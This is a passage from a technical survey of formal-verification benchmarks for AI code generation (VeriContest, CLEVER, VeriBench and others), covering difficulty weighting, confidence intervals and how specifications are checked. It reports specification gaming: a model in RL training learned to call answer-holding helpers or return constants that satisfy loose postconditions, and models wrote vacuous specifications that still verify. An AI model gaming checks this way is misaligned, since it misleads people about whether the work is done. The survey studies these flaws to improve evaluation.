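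These labels have their own problems. The Hard group includes any loop that needs an invariant, whether the loop adds up a list or schedules meetings. Most of VeriContest would probably be Hard by this definition, including many problems that LeetCode labels Easy. The label can also depend on how someone writes the solution, so a function that adds up a list could be Medium if it uses recursion and Hard if it uses a loop. The designer also needs a solution before applying the label, while a website's label is available from the start.

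### The vericoding benchmark's results in 2025

Bursuc and colleagues built the vericoding benchmark from verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Language models translated many of the specifications from one verification language to another and wrote new ones for material that had none.

As a group, the nine models tested in 2025 solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%. It is tempting to conclude that Verus is easier than Lean for AI systems, but the results by source are less consistent:

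| Source | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen (Verus programs) | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval (short Python exercises) | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| VERINA (Lean benchmark) | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| APPS (Python programming problems) | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| NumpyTriple (library documentation) | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| NumpySimple (library documentation) | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
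| DafnyBench (Dafny programs) | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| BigNum (arithmetic on very large numbers) | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Dafny has the highest success rate on every source. Lean does better than Verus on NumpySimple and BigNum, and the two are almost level on APPS and DafnyBench. Much of Lean's low overall rate comes from NumpyTriple, which supplies a quarter of the Lean tasks. Its specifications rely on a new Lean feature for reasoning about programs, and the models had probably seen few examples of this style. Without NumpyTriple, the rates would be about 40% for Verus and 33% for Lean, a gap of 7 points instead of 17.

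The tasks in a row aren't always equivalent, either. The Lean tasks in the HumanEval row come from CLEVER, so people wrote their specifications separately from the Dafny and Verus ones. The difference between 93.2% and 8.1% therefore reflects both the language and the specifications. Verus tasks also involve overflow, and the translations from Dafny often converted number types badly.

VerifyThisBench gives every tool the same task descriptions, and even Dafny's lead depends on the model there. After feedback, o3-mini passed 21.4% of tasks in Verus and 9.7% in Dafny, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 1.3% in Verus and 11.0% in Dafny. The models write their own specifications in this benchmark, so some of these differences may come from loose specifications. In AlgoVeri, which supplies matched specifications, Dafny came first for every model, but the order of Verus and Lean still varied.

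The 2025 rates are now far out of date, at least for Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks. The nine earlier models had together solved 31% of them. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% with five attempts and no extended reasoning. The same model solved 95.0% when it ran as an agent that could reason, search Lean's mathematical library and make up to 50 calls per task. BigNum was still the hardest source, but the agent solved 87% of its tasks.

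### How the quality of the source affects the score

Yao used 423 of the 6,368 Lean tasks that passed the benchmark's quality checks, keeping only the VERINA, VerifiedCogen and BigNum groups. In the other groups, a model wrote the specifications from informal documentation or translated them from Python exercises, or the specifications came partly from programs scraped from GitHub.

A model had also translated VerifiedCogen and BigNum into Lean, but from formal specifications in Verus and Dafny, which leave less room for guessing. If a function's documentation says only that it returns the position of the largest element, and two elements are equally large, the translator has to decide which position is correct, or whether both are. A formal postcondition would already have settled this. But a formal specification can still be translated badly. In the sample that Bursuc and colleagues inspected,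 some Verus versions of BigNum no longer matched the Dafny originals.

Even VERINA, which needed no translation, includes the 23 tasks where Harmonic's Aristotle proved that the reference program doesn't meet its specification. Yao's agent still solved 182 of the 189 tasks. It could do so because the vericoding benchmark removes the reference program, so the agent can write a different one that meets the specification.

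In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each Dafny task on how well its specification matched the description, how much of the solution the specification gave away, and how difficult the task was. Tan also worked on the original benchmark. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 met the standard. The pass rate was 81% for BigNum, 66% for DafnyBench, and 29% for APPS. Some tasks failed only because they were too easy, so these figures don't measure how many specifications were wrong.

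One of the APPS tasks is to compute the area of a farm left after roads take up part of it. The specification defines a helper function that computes a × b − a − b + 1 and requires the program's result to equal the helper's output. A model can solve the task by calling the helper, without working out the formula. The specification is correct, and a proof of the resulting program is valid, but the task no longer tests whether the model can solve the original problem.

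Tan discovered the extent of this while training a small model on the APPS tasks, with a reward of 1 for each program that Dafny verified and 0.1 for one that only compiled. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58. Tan looked at a sample of the programs and found that many were very short. Some called a helper function that already contained the answer, and others returned a constant that satisfied a loose postcondition. In a second run, on tasks from all sources that had met the standard, the average reward never rose above 0.25. The second set was harder partly because it excluded trivial tasks, but the first run had also rewarded the model for solving problems made easy by their specifications.

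## How the mix of easy and hard problems determines the score

A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of easy and hard problems as well as on the system. Suppose a system proves 30% of easy problems and 5% of hard ones. It will score 25% on a benchmark with 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones, but only 10% on one with 20 easy problems and 80 hard ones.

VeriContest's results come in six difficulty strata, which are groups of problems from the same website with similar difficulty labels. If a stratum has n problems and the system solves a share r of them, the overall score is

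score = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + n₆r₆) / 1,006

so each stratum counts in proportion to its size.

### How VeriContest came to favour easy problems

The table gives each stratum's share of the problems from its own website. Xie and colleagues published the figures in the first two columns, and the last column follows from the number of problems in each stratum.

| Stratum | Before screening | After screening | Final benchmark |
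|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode Easy | 25.8% | 40.2% | 49.7% |
| LeetCode Medium | 50.5% | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| LeetCode Hard | 23.7% | 16.3% | 8.4% |
| Codeforces 800–1000 | 29.3% | 42.5% | 55.6% |
| Codeforces 1100–1300 | 22.1% | 28.3% | 25.4% |
| Codeforces 1400–1900 | 48.6% | 29.2% | 19.0% |

Easy problems made up a quarter of the LeetCode pool but half of the LeetCode problems in the benchmark, while Hard ones fell from almost a quarter to a twelfth. The share of Codeforces problems in the hardest group fell from nearly half to a fifth. Screening and the time limit on proofs both removed hard problems more often than easy ones.

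In the first Codeforces column, 29.3% of problems are in the easiest stratum. That would be 161 of the 548 problems that the agent screened, but 173 of the 407 left after screening (42.5%) were in that stratum, so the column can't describe the 548. It probably describes all 6,062 eligible problems, in which case the change between the first two columns also reflects how the team chose the 548.

### Reweighting GPT-5.5's scores

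GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each problem. The numbers of successes below are worked back from the published percentages.

| Stratum | Problems | Proofs accepted | Solved end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode Easy | 359 | 60 (16.7%) | 36 (10.0%) |
| LeetCode Medium | 302 | 20 (6.6%) | 14 (4.6%) |
| LeetCode Hard | 61 | 4 (6.6%) | 1 (1.6%) |
| Codeforces 800–1000 | 158 | 48 (30.4%) | 14 (8.9%) |
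| Codeforces 1100–1300 | 72 | 5 (6.9%) | 2 (2.8%) |
| Codeforces 1400–1900 | 54 | 2 (3.7%) | 1 (1.9%) |
| All | 1,006 | 139 (13.8%) | 68 (6.8%) |

The easiest stratum from each site supplies 108 of the 139 accepted proofs, although these two strata contain only about half of the problems.

Now suppose that each site's problems had kept the mix they had before screening, and that GPT-5.5's success rate in each stratum stayed the same. Its proof scores would be:

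- LeetCode: 0.258 × 16.7% + 0.505 × 6.6% + 0.237 × 6.6% = 9.2%
- Codeforces: 0.293 × 30.4% + 0.221 × 6.9% + 0.486 × 3.7% = 12.2%

With the current 722 problems from LeetCode and 284 from Codeforces, the overall proof score would be about 10% instead of 13.8%. By the same calculation, the end-to-end score would fall from 6.8% to 5.0%.

These lower figures show how the mix affects the score. They don't estimate how GPT-5.5 would do on the excluded problems, because the calculation assumes the excluded Hard problems are as easy to prove as the 61 that remain, and they are probably harder.

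### When the mix changes which model is ahead

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same proof score as GPT-5.5, with 136 accepted proofs to GPT-5.5's 139. Changing the weights is enough to remove or reverse this small lead:

| Weight given to each stratum | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems, as published | 13.8% | 13.5% |
| Share before screening, with each site's total unchanged | 10.1% | 10.1% |
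| Equal | 11.8% | 12.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 does better with equal weights mainly because it proved 12 of the 72 problems in the middle Codeforces stratum, while GPT-5.5 proved 5. None of these gaps is large enough to show that either model is better at proofs.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how much the mix can change the gap between two models. Every problem is placed on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Let W be the smallest average distance the problems would have to move along this scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the mix one cares about. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. Switching between the two mixes can change the overall gap by at most L × W. For example, if W is 0.1 and L is 20 percentage points over the whole scale, the gap can change by at most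 2 points. A model that leads by more than 2 points on the mix one cares about will therefore also lead on the benchmark.

The team estimated W for 25 popular benchmarks, none of them about verification, using an even spread of difficulty as the target. W was at least 0.1 for ten of them, including HumanEval, the set of Python exercises behind CLEVER. Sun, Yu and colleagues argue that an even spread is a reasonable default when nobody has specified another target, though it isn't always the right one. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested the effect directly by drawing sets of 1,000 questions in four ways. The method changed models' scores and sometimes reversed the ranking of two models.

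The mix of sources affects the score in the same way. Bursuc and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 30.9% of the Verus tasks in the vericoding benchmark and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 24.6%. GPT-5 did much better than Claude on NumpyTriple, the group based on library documentation, which supplies 581 of the 2,166 tasks. Without that group, GPT-5's lead would shrink from about 6 percentage points to about 2.

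Leaving out a source can also change the headline figure. The 27% success rate for Lean excludes FVAPPS, the group of 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications. At least one model solved 41.8% of those tasks, so including them would have raised the Lean figure to about 36%. Excluding them was reasonable, but a reader who compares the 27% with another Lean score needs to know they were left out.

### Why Codeforces looks easier

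GPT-5.5 proved 19.4% of the Codeforces problems and 11.6% of the LeetCode problems. The difference comes entirely from the easiest Codeforces stratum. In the other two Codeforces strata it proved 7 of 126 problems (5.6%), slightly less than its 6.6% on LeetCode's Medium and Hard problems.

Of the 158 problems in that easiest stratum, 118 are rated exactly 800. A post by Remosk, a Codeforces user, gives the range of ratings as 800 to 3500, so a problem that nearly every contestant can solve gets the same 800 as one that is a little harder. The stratum may therefore contain many problems that are easier than a typical LeetCode Easy problem. Shorter proofs don't seem to explain the higher score, since the median reference proof is 110 lines for Codeforces and 77 for LeetCode, though the easiest stratum could be an exception.

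Codeforces and LeetCode label difficulty on different scales. Codeforces rates both problems and contestants, and a contestant whose rating equals a problem's rating has a 50% chance of solving it in a typical contest, according to the founder's explanation relayed in *Setting problem difficulties* (tem_shett, 2020). LeetCode sorts problems into three broad categories that are not tied to contestants' ratings, so one cannot tell from the labels whether a LeetCode Medium problem corresponds to a Codeforces rating of 1200 or 1600. "Hardest" also means different things for the two sites, because the Codeforces problems here stop at 1900, about the middle of that site's range, while LeetCode Hard has no upper limit.

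A Codeforces rating reduces a problem's difficulty to one number. The Codeforces user greateric points out that some problems are "hit or miss" and others more standard. Two problems can both be rated 1600 even if the chance of solving one rises steeply with a contestant's rating and the chance of solving the other rises slowly.

Which site's problems are easier also depends on the task. GPT-5.5 wrote correct specifications for 60.8% of the LeetCode problems and 47.9% of the Codeforces problems. It also did better on LeetCode end to end, solving 7.1% of the problems compared with 6.0% on Codeforces, but its proof score was higher on Codeforces. If Codeforces supplied 80% of the benchmark and the rates for each site stayed the same, GPT-5.5's proof score would rise to 17.8% and its end-to-end score would fall to 6.2%.

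### How precise the scores are

GPT-5.5 proved the same share of LeetCode's Medium and Hard problems, 6.6%. This is weak evidence that Hard problems are no harder to prove, because there are only 61 of them and a slightly different selection could have given quite a different result.

A confidence interval measures this uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's problems as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical pool of similar problems. The aim is to estimate the model's success rate on the whole pool, which here would contain Hard problems that could pass the same screening and time limit. If that rate is r, the success rate in a sample of n problems typically differs from r by about one standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n).

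The simplest 95% interval uses the observed rate for r and extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For 4 successes out of 61, the standard error is 3.2 points and the interval runs from 0.3% to 12.8%. For the hardest Codeforces stratum, with 2 successes out of 54, the interval runs from −1.3% to 8.7%, which includes impossible negative rates. When a model solves no problems, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did end to end on the 72 problems in the middle Codeforces stratum, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain.

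Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small benchmarks.

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from the possible true rate. For the 61 Hard problems, the limits are 2.6% and 15.7%:

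- If the true rate were 15.7%, the standard error would be √(0.157 × 0.843 / 61), or 4.7 points, and 15.7 − 1.96 × 4.7 is about 6.6.
- If the true rate were 2.6%, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and 2.6 + 1.96 × 2.0 is also about 6.6.

GPT-5.5's true rate on such Hard problems could therefore be less than half its rate on Medium ones, or more than double. The interval for its proof score on the whole benchmark is much narrower, from 11.7% to 16.0%.

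A model may give different answers when it runs again, and the published VeriContest intervals don't include this variation. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

#### Comparing two models on the same problems

Two models often solve the same problems, so Miller recommends comparing their results problem by problem. McNemar's test does this using the problems that only one model solved. If the models were equally good, each would solve half of these problems on average.

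GPT-5.5 had nine more accepted proofs than Gemini 3.1 Pro, 139 to 130. The p-value was 0.45, meaning that equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven 45% of the time. This result corresponds to roughly 60 problems that only GPT-5.5 proved and 50 that only Gemini proved. End to end, GPT-5.5 solved 68 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 35, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for that difference (p = 0.000067).

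The test has little power in the hardest strata. If one model solves every problem that another solves, it must also solve at least six more for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, because 2 × (1/2)⁶ is 0.03 while 2 × (1/2)⁵ is 0.06. GPT-5.5 proved only four of the 61 Hard problems, so the test couldn't show that it is better than a model that proved none. A better model would have to prove at least ten for the test to detect the difference.

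This is a floor effect, because the scores are so close to zero that they have little room to differ. Scores near 100% also change little with the mix. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for at least 95.8% of the problems in every stratum, so restoring the mix from before screening only raises its score from 97.5% to about 98.1%. Serbanuta and colleagues' agents proved the whole benchmark in Lean, so they would score 100% with any mix. Harder problems still took them more time and money. The median proof took 2.4 minutes and cost $0.87 in the group that Serbanuta and colleagues estimated to be easiest, compared with 8.6 minutes and $2.63 in the hardest.

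### What VeriContest Lite preserves

VeriContest Lite, the 300-problem version, has 215 LeetCode problems (107 Easy, 90 Medium and 18 Hard) and 85 from Codeforces.

Xie and colleagues chose Lite's 300 problems by stratified sampling, dividing the places among the sites and difficulty levels in proportion to the full benchmark. Within each level, they sorted the problems by reference proof length, cut the list into as many sections as there were places, and drew one problem at random from each. If a problem didn't meet Lite's requirements, they replaced it with the eligible problem closest in proof length. For LeetCode, the median proof length is 76 lines in Lite and 77 in the full benchmark.

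Across all 60 comparisons with the full benchmark, the largest difference is 2.92 points, for Gemini 3 Flash at writing code (53.08% on the full set and 56.00% on Lite). A simple random sample of 300 would have a standard error of about 2.4 points for a score near 50%, so the agreement is good.

A difference of a point or two matters more when scores are low. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 3.58% end to end on the full benchmark but 2.00% on Lite, a relative drop of more than 40%. Models with close scores can also change rank. Given both the description and the specification, GPT-5.5 writes correct code more often than Claude Opus 4.7 on the full benchmark (84.49% to 80.62%) but slightly less often on Lite.

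Lite has the same mix of difficulties as the full benchmark, so its score is also weighted toward easy problems. It also gives less information about hard ones. If a model proves exactly one of Lite's 18 Hard problems, the Wilson interval for its success rate on Hard problems runs from 1% to 26%.

To learn more about hard problems from a sample of 300, a designer could take 50 problems from each of the six strata, then weight the six success rates by the strata's sizes in the full benchmark. The overall score would usually be less precise, but the sample would include 50 Hard problems instead of 18.

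### What to report

A benchmark's results should include a score for each source and difficulty level, along with the number of problems and successes. Readers can then calculate confidence intervals and reweight the scores for the mix of problems they care about. Miller suggests reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score, although a Wilson interval is better when a score is based on few problems.

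Xie and colleagues publish scores by stratum for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for the other eight models. Readers therefore can't check whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's proof score, which is less than a point below GPT-5.5's, depends on the mix of easy and hard problems.

Authors can also do some of the reweighting themselves. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, recalculates every score with each source removed in turn, and again with equal weight for each level of urgency. Removing a source changed scores by up to 13.5 points and moved one model five places in the ranking, but the best and worst models stayed the same.

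Publishing each model's pass or fail result on each problem would be even more useful. Anyone could then reweight the scores or run paired tests, which need per-problem results.

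## Specifications: how they are scored, and how their errors pass for difficulty

An end-to-end score depends on how the benchmark decides whether a model's specification is right. If the benchmark gets this wrong, a model can lose credit for good work or get credit for a specification that requires almost nothing.

When Xie and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the description of LeetCode 34, finding the first and last positions of a target in a sorted array, it wrote a correct program with two binary searches. The program passed every test and Verus accepted the proof. But the whole postcondition was `result.len() == 2`, which only requires the output to have two entries, so a program that always returns [0, 0] would also satisfy it. The precondition didn't require the array to be sorted.

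GPT-5.5 wrote a much better specification for the same problem. It required the array to be sorted and the returned positions to lie inside the array and hold the target. Verus rejected this attempt because the proof did not connect the sorted order to the loop invariant.

VeriContest counts both attempts as failures, Claude's because of the specification and GPT-5.5's because of the proof. A benchmark that checked only that the verifier accepted the result and that the program passed its tests would have passed Claude and failed GPT-5.5. A benchmark can check the specification itself by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to a reference specification, running it on correct and incorrect outputs, or having a language model judge how much of the reference it covers.

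### Proving equivalence to a reference

CLEVER, the set of 161 Python exercises in Lean, requires a proof. The model writes a specification from the description alone. It then receives the reference specification and has to prove that the two are equivalent. Write P(f, x) if program f behaves correctly on input x according to the model's specification, and Q(f, x) if it does so according to the reference. The model has to prove that, for every program f,

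(P(f, x) for every x) if and only if (Q(f, x) for every x)

Exactly the same programs satisfy both specifications. Lean's kernel checks the proof, so a pass doesn't depend on the choice of tests or on anyone's opinion.

The rule breaks down when no program can satisfy either specification. One of CLEVER's references requires a list of length n for every integer n, including negative ones. No list has length −1, so no program satisfies this reference. Any other impossible specification is then "equivalent" to it, even if it describes a different problem, because every program fails both. Sosso and colleagues found two accepted proofs of this kind when they audited CLEVER. They suggest requiring P(f, x) and Q(f, x) to agree on each input separately, or requiring a program that satisfies each specification.

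A model can also fail because the description has more than one reasonable meaning. One entry asks for the positive numbers in a list. The reference specification ignores order, so for [3, −1, 2] it accepts both [3, 2] and [2, 3]. The agents' specifications required the original order and accepted only [3, 2]. They aren't equivalent to the reference, so no proof of equivalence exists.

### What the audit of CLEVER found

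Sosso and colleagues ran three agents on all 161 entries: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. An agent that couldn't prove equivalence could report that one of the specifications was wrong, or that both were valid readings. The audit found:

- errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications;
- 4 entries that are impossible because of other fixed parts of the benchmark, such as the one that depends on the Collatz conjecture;
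- 13 entries with a valid reading that differs from the reference.

Two entries belong to two of these groups, so the audit found a problem with 95 entries, or 59% of the benchmark.

Slips in writing Lean caused 48 of the 80 faulty references. The most common was "and" in place of "if ... then". For an entry that asks for 2ⁿ modulo p, the reference requires p to be positive *and* the result to be correct. This is false when p is 0, whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy the specification. It should have required a correct result *if* p is positive. Missing brackets caused another 12 errors. In 21 entries, the reference describes the wrong behaviour. For example, the reference for an encryption task shifts the letters in the wrong direction, so it describes decryption.

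The final list of faults came from Claude's runs, but the other agents' findings mostly matched it. Between them, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 entries where the audit found a fault in the reference or in a helper function it uses.

The table counts an entry if any of an agent's runs succeeded. "Valid" means the agent judged its specification to be an acceptable reading of the description, whether or not it matched the reference.

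| Model | Valid specifications (of 161) | Proved equivalent to the reference (of 161) | End to end, original rule (of 161) | End to end, own valid specification (of 157) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 | 67 | 59 | 151 (96.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 56 | 142 (90.4%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 35 | 118 (75.2%) |

(Claude's first three figures include an extra run, in which it could write several specifications for each entry it hadn't yet matched. Without that run, it solved 55 entries under the original rule.)

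In CLEVER's original evaluation in 2025, the best systems solved one entry of the 161, with older models and ten minutes per attempt.

Claude's two end-to-end scores, 59 of 161 (37%) and 96.2%, use different sets of entries and different scoring rules. Only 78 entries have a sound reference and no other obstacle. All 59 of Claude's successes under the original rule are among them, a success rate of 76%. Removing the defective entries therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from accepting specifications based on a different interpretation of the description from the reference's.

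The 96.2% figure is the less reliable one because it counts programs that Claude proved correct against its own specifications, and Claude also judged whether those specifications were valid. The auditors inspected Claude's work for evident errors. CLEVER's creators confirmed the faults in the references but did not review the agents' specifications.

Better instructions did little to help Claude match the references. In a second run, Sosso and colleagues gave it general advice on matters such as edge cases, along with example inputs and tests. The number of valid specifications rose from 147 to 157, but the number equivalent to the reference fell from 59 to 56. In the extra run, Claude wrote 290 specifications for 105 entries, and only 15 of them, from 11 entries, matched. Much of the apparent difficulty lay in guessing which choices the reference's author had made.

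### Running a specification on right and wrong outputs

VeriContest uses a proof of equivalence only for preconditions, which are usually simple. GPT-5.5 tries to prove that the generated precondition allows every input the reference allows, and vice versa. It can try to repair a failed proof up to five times. If it still fails, human experts compare the two preconditions.

Xie and colleagues judged that current models could not reliably prove two postconditions equivalent, so they wrote Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition into a Rust program. The program takes an input and an output, and should return true if the output is correct and false otherwise. For the array [2, 4, 4, 4, 9] and the target 4, a good postcondition for LeetCode 34 accepts [1, 3] and rejects [1, 2]. Claude's postcondition fails because it accepts both.

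The reference program produces the correct outputs. The wrong ones come from five subtly broken versions of the program written by a language model, from versions in which an automatic tool has made small changes such as swapping an operator, and from a script that alters correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1. The median problem has about 270 correct outputs and 2,610 wrong ones.

This method has an advantage over CLEVER's because its tests depend on a program that the website's judge accepted, so a mistake in the reference postcondition doesn't carry over to them. But a postcondition can pass every test and still be wrong in a rare case the tests miss. Problems with yes-or-no answers also have only one wrong output for each input.

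The rule for preconditions can be too strict. Suppose a model leaves out the limits on the size of the numbers in LeetCode 34. The binary search doesn't need them, so the model can prove its program correct for a wider range of inputs. This guarantee is stronger than the reference requires, but the specification fails because its preconditions are no longer equivalent to the reference's.

#### Errors in VeriContest's own specifications

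The team corrected 132 reference specifications, including the 73 with loose postconditions, another 45 that people found while reviewing the agent's work, and 14 that they found in a separate review of the preconditions.

LeetCode 1276 had one of the faulty specifications. The task is to find how many large and small burgers would use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices exactly, or to return an empty list if this is impossible. The original postcondition allowed a two-number answer only if an exact solution existed, but it always allowed an empty list, even when there was a solution. Two experts initially disagreed about whether this needed fixing. The team then changed "if" to "if and only if".

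#### Why harder problems are harder to check

Post2Exe could convert 854 of the 1,006 reference postconditions. It failed more often on harder problems:

| Problems | Postconditions it could not convert |
|---|---|
| LeetCode Easy | 5.3% |
| LeetCode Medium | 12.3% |
| LeetCode Hard | 18.0% |
| Codeforces, rated up to 1300 | 27% |
| Codeforces, rated 1400 or more | 41% |

Post2Exe can't handle statements about infinitely many values or about every sequence of some kind. Such statements are common when a problem asks for the best possible answer. In the meeting problem, for instance, the postcondition requires that no selection of non-overlapping meetings be larger than the program's answer. If the postcondition represents selections as sequences of positions, Post2Exe can't turn it into a program.

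People have to check the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't convert, and these are harder for people too. Two reviewers initially agreed on 86% of them, compared with 99% of the preconditions. They resolved the other 21 postconditions by discussion and found 10 of them too loose.

Scores on hard problems probably depend more on human judgement, although a model's own postcondition may be easier or harder to convert than the reference postcondition. A designer could avoid relying on judgement by keeping only problems whose reference postconditions convert. That would remove 18% of the Hard LeetCode problems but only 5% of the Easy ones, and the benchmark already leans toward easy problems.

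### Judging how much a specification covers

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues) gives partial credit instead of a pass or fail. Each of its 884 tasks starts from a Python file with a short description, a working program and tests, so the task differs from synthesis from a description alone. The agent has to write a Lean version of the program, state theorems about what it does, and prove them.

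An agent's score is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three numbers between 0 and 1: whether Lean accepts the file's syntax and types, whether the agent proved its theorems, and how fully those theorems cover the reference's. An agent that scores 1 on the first two and 0.1 on coverage gets 0.46. An ordinary average would give it 0.7.

Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 0.29 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22. Lean accepted the syntax and types of every file they wrote, but their coverage was at most 0.105. No agent's coverage exceeded 0.156.

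These coverage figures are rough because they come from a language model, whose judgements correlated at 0.52 with those of five human raters. Adjusting the model's scale to fit human ratings raised the correlation to 0.70 on new tasks. The rank correlation, which measures whether the model and the raters put the answers in the same order, was only about 0.32. The references were also imperfect, scoring about 0.72 on a combined measure of whether they passed their tests and had complete proofs.

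A specification can have low coverage without being too loose. For a program that sorts integers, it is enough to require that the output be in order and be a rearrangement of the input. A reference might also include theorems that the length stays the same and that sorting twice gives the same result as sorting once. Both follow from those two requirements, but a judge comparing two lists of theorems might count them as missing. Miranda and colleagues check such implications with proofs where they can and use the judge for the rest.

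### Whether agents can write the right specification

VeriContest's specification scores understate what GPT-5.5 can do, because 72% of its failures were syntax errors. The published rates imply that about 310 of its 1,006 specifications had syntax errors. Of the roughly 695 others, 575 (83%) were correct, compared with the published score of 57%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same calculation gives 42% instead of 27%. An agent that can run Verus would see its syntax errors and could correct many of them.

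High verification rates can overstate what a model has specified. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the outputs for HumanEval, but only 5.3% of the accepted outputs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a condition defined in the separate specification file. For outputs without a postcondition, Dafny had checked things such as whether the program finishes, but not whether its answer is right.

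That result is weak evidence about the model's ability, because Claude probably followed the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition. The criterion behind the 1.9% is also strict, since a postcondition can be complete without referring to a separate file.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every part of a program to have a postcondition that refers to the specification. They made ten attempts at each of 687 LeetCode problems from VeriContest:

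| Stage | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|
| Started | 6,870 |
| Every part verified | 1,545 |
| Also passed the hidden tests | 1,316 |
| Also passed VeriContest's checks on the specification | 535 |

Of the attempts whose program was fully verified and passed the tests, 59% failed the checks on the specification. Some of these may have had only a harmless difference in the precondition, but the rate still shows that verification and passing tests are weak evidence that the specification is correct.

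#### Contest problems, with tools

*Verus-SpecGym* gave agents a fairer chance to write a good specification. They could run Verus, read its documentation and try drafts on three sample tests, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes for each of the 581 Codeforces problems. To succeed, a specification had to pass every hidden test, including those based on competitors' "hacks". Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%.

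Many of the failures were specifications that were too loose. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs. Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs lowered its score by 19 points.

Few of these errors come from misunderstanding the problem. Among problems with only one correct output per input, the team looked at 187 for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The model solved 153 of them (82%) in Python.

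#### Real software issues

*SWE-Proof* uses 500 reported issues from existing Python projects, each with a known fix, rather than contest problems. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cuts off part of a histogram because it calculates the plot's boundaries from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires the boundary box to contain every original point and each side of the box to touch at least one.

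The team tested Claude Opus 4.8 with three verification tools: Nagini, Lean, and Velvet, which is built on Lean. An issue counted as resolved if the model's code change passed the project's hidden tests.

| What the model worked from | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| The issue, with instructions to write and use its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
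| The issue and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

(The ranges cover the three tools.)

A correct specification helped considerably, but one the model wrote itself did not. To find out why, the team had the model write specifications without seeing the fix, and three language-model auditors tested each specification with candidate programs to look for errors. A specification passed if most auditors accepted it. The pass rate was 46.0% with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean.

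The most common fault was incomplete coverage, found in 37% to 52% of specifications. A fix often involves several functions, and the model would describe some correctly but leave out others. These faults were linked to failure on the issue itself. The model's own specification failed the audit for 51% of the issues the model resolved and 92% of those it did not.

The ten-point gain from correct specifications may overstate how much the model loses by writing poor ones. The agent that prepared the correct specifications had seen the fix and the hidden tests. The team checked that the specifications didn't give away the fix, but the specifications may still have answered questions that the issue left open. A model couldn't get those answers just by being better at writing specifications.

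#### Comparing these results with the CLEVER audit

In the CLEVER audit, the agents wrote valid specifications for 87% to 99% of the entries, far above the rates for contest problems and real software. Lenient judging could explain some of the difference. In Verus-SpecGym, GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications and approved 49 of the 191 that had failed a test, or about a quarter.

But an error rate like that would hardly change the audit's result. In the first run, Claude found faults in 10 of its own 161 specifications. If it had missed a quarter of the faulty ones, there would be three or four more, and the share of valid specifications would fall from 91% to about 89%. Claude may have missed more than that, but it had a better chance of noticing errors because it had to compare each specification with the reference and try to prove the two equivalent.

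The tasks probably explain more of the difference. CLEVER's entries are short functions, and the audit accepted any defensible reading of the description. A contest problem has more rules about its inputs, and the hidden tests allow only one reading. An issue in a large project may not mention every function that has to change. By 2026, agents could write an acceptable specification for most short functions. The best agent did so for about three quarters of the contest problems, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so for about half of the real issues. None of these studies tested a model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, which proved all of VeriContest in Lean from supplied specifications, so current agents may do better.

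Missing requirements were a common fault in all of these settings, as in Claude's postcondition for LeetCode 34 and the functions left out in SWE-Proof. They were also the main fault in the specifications Claude wrote for CLEVER.

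## Whether the program must also be fast
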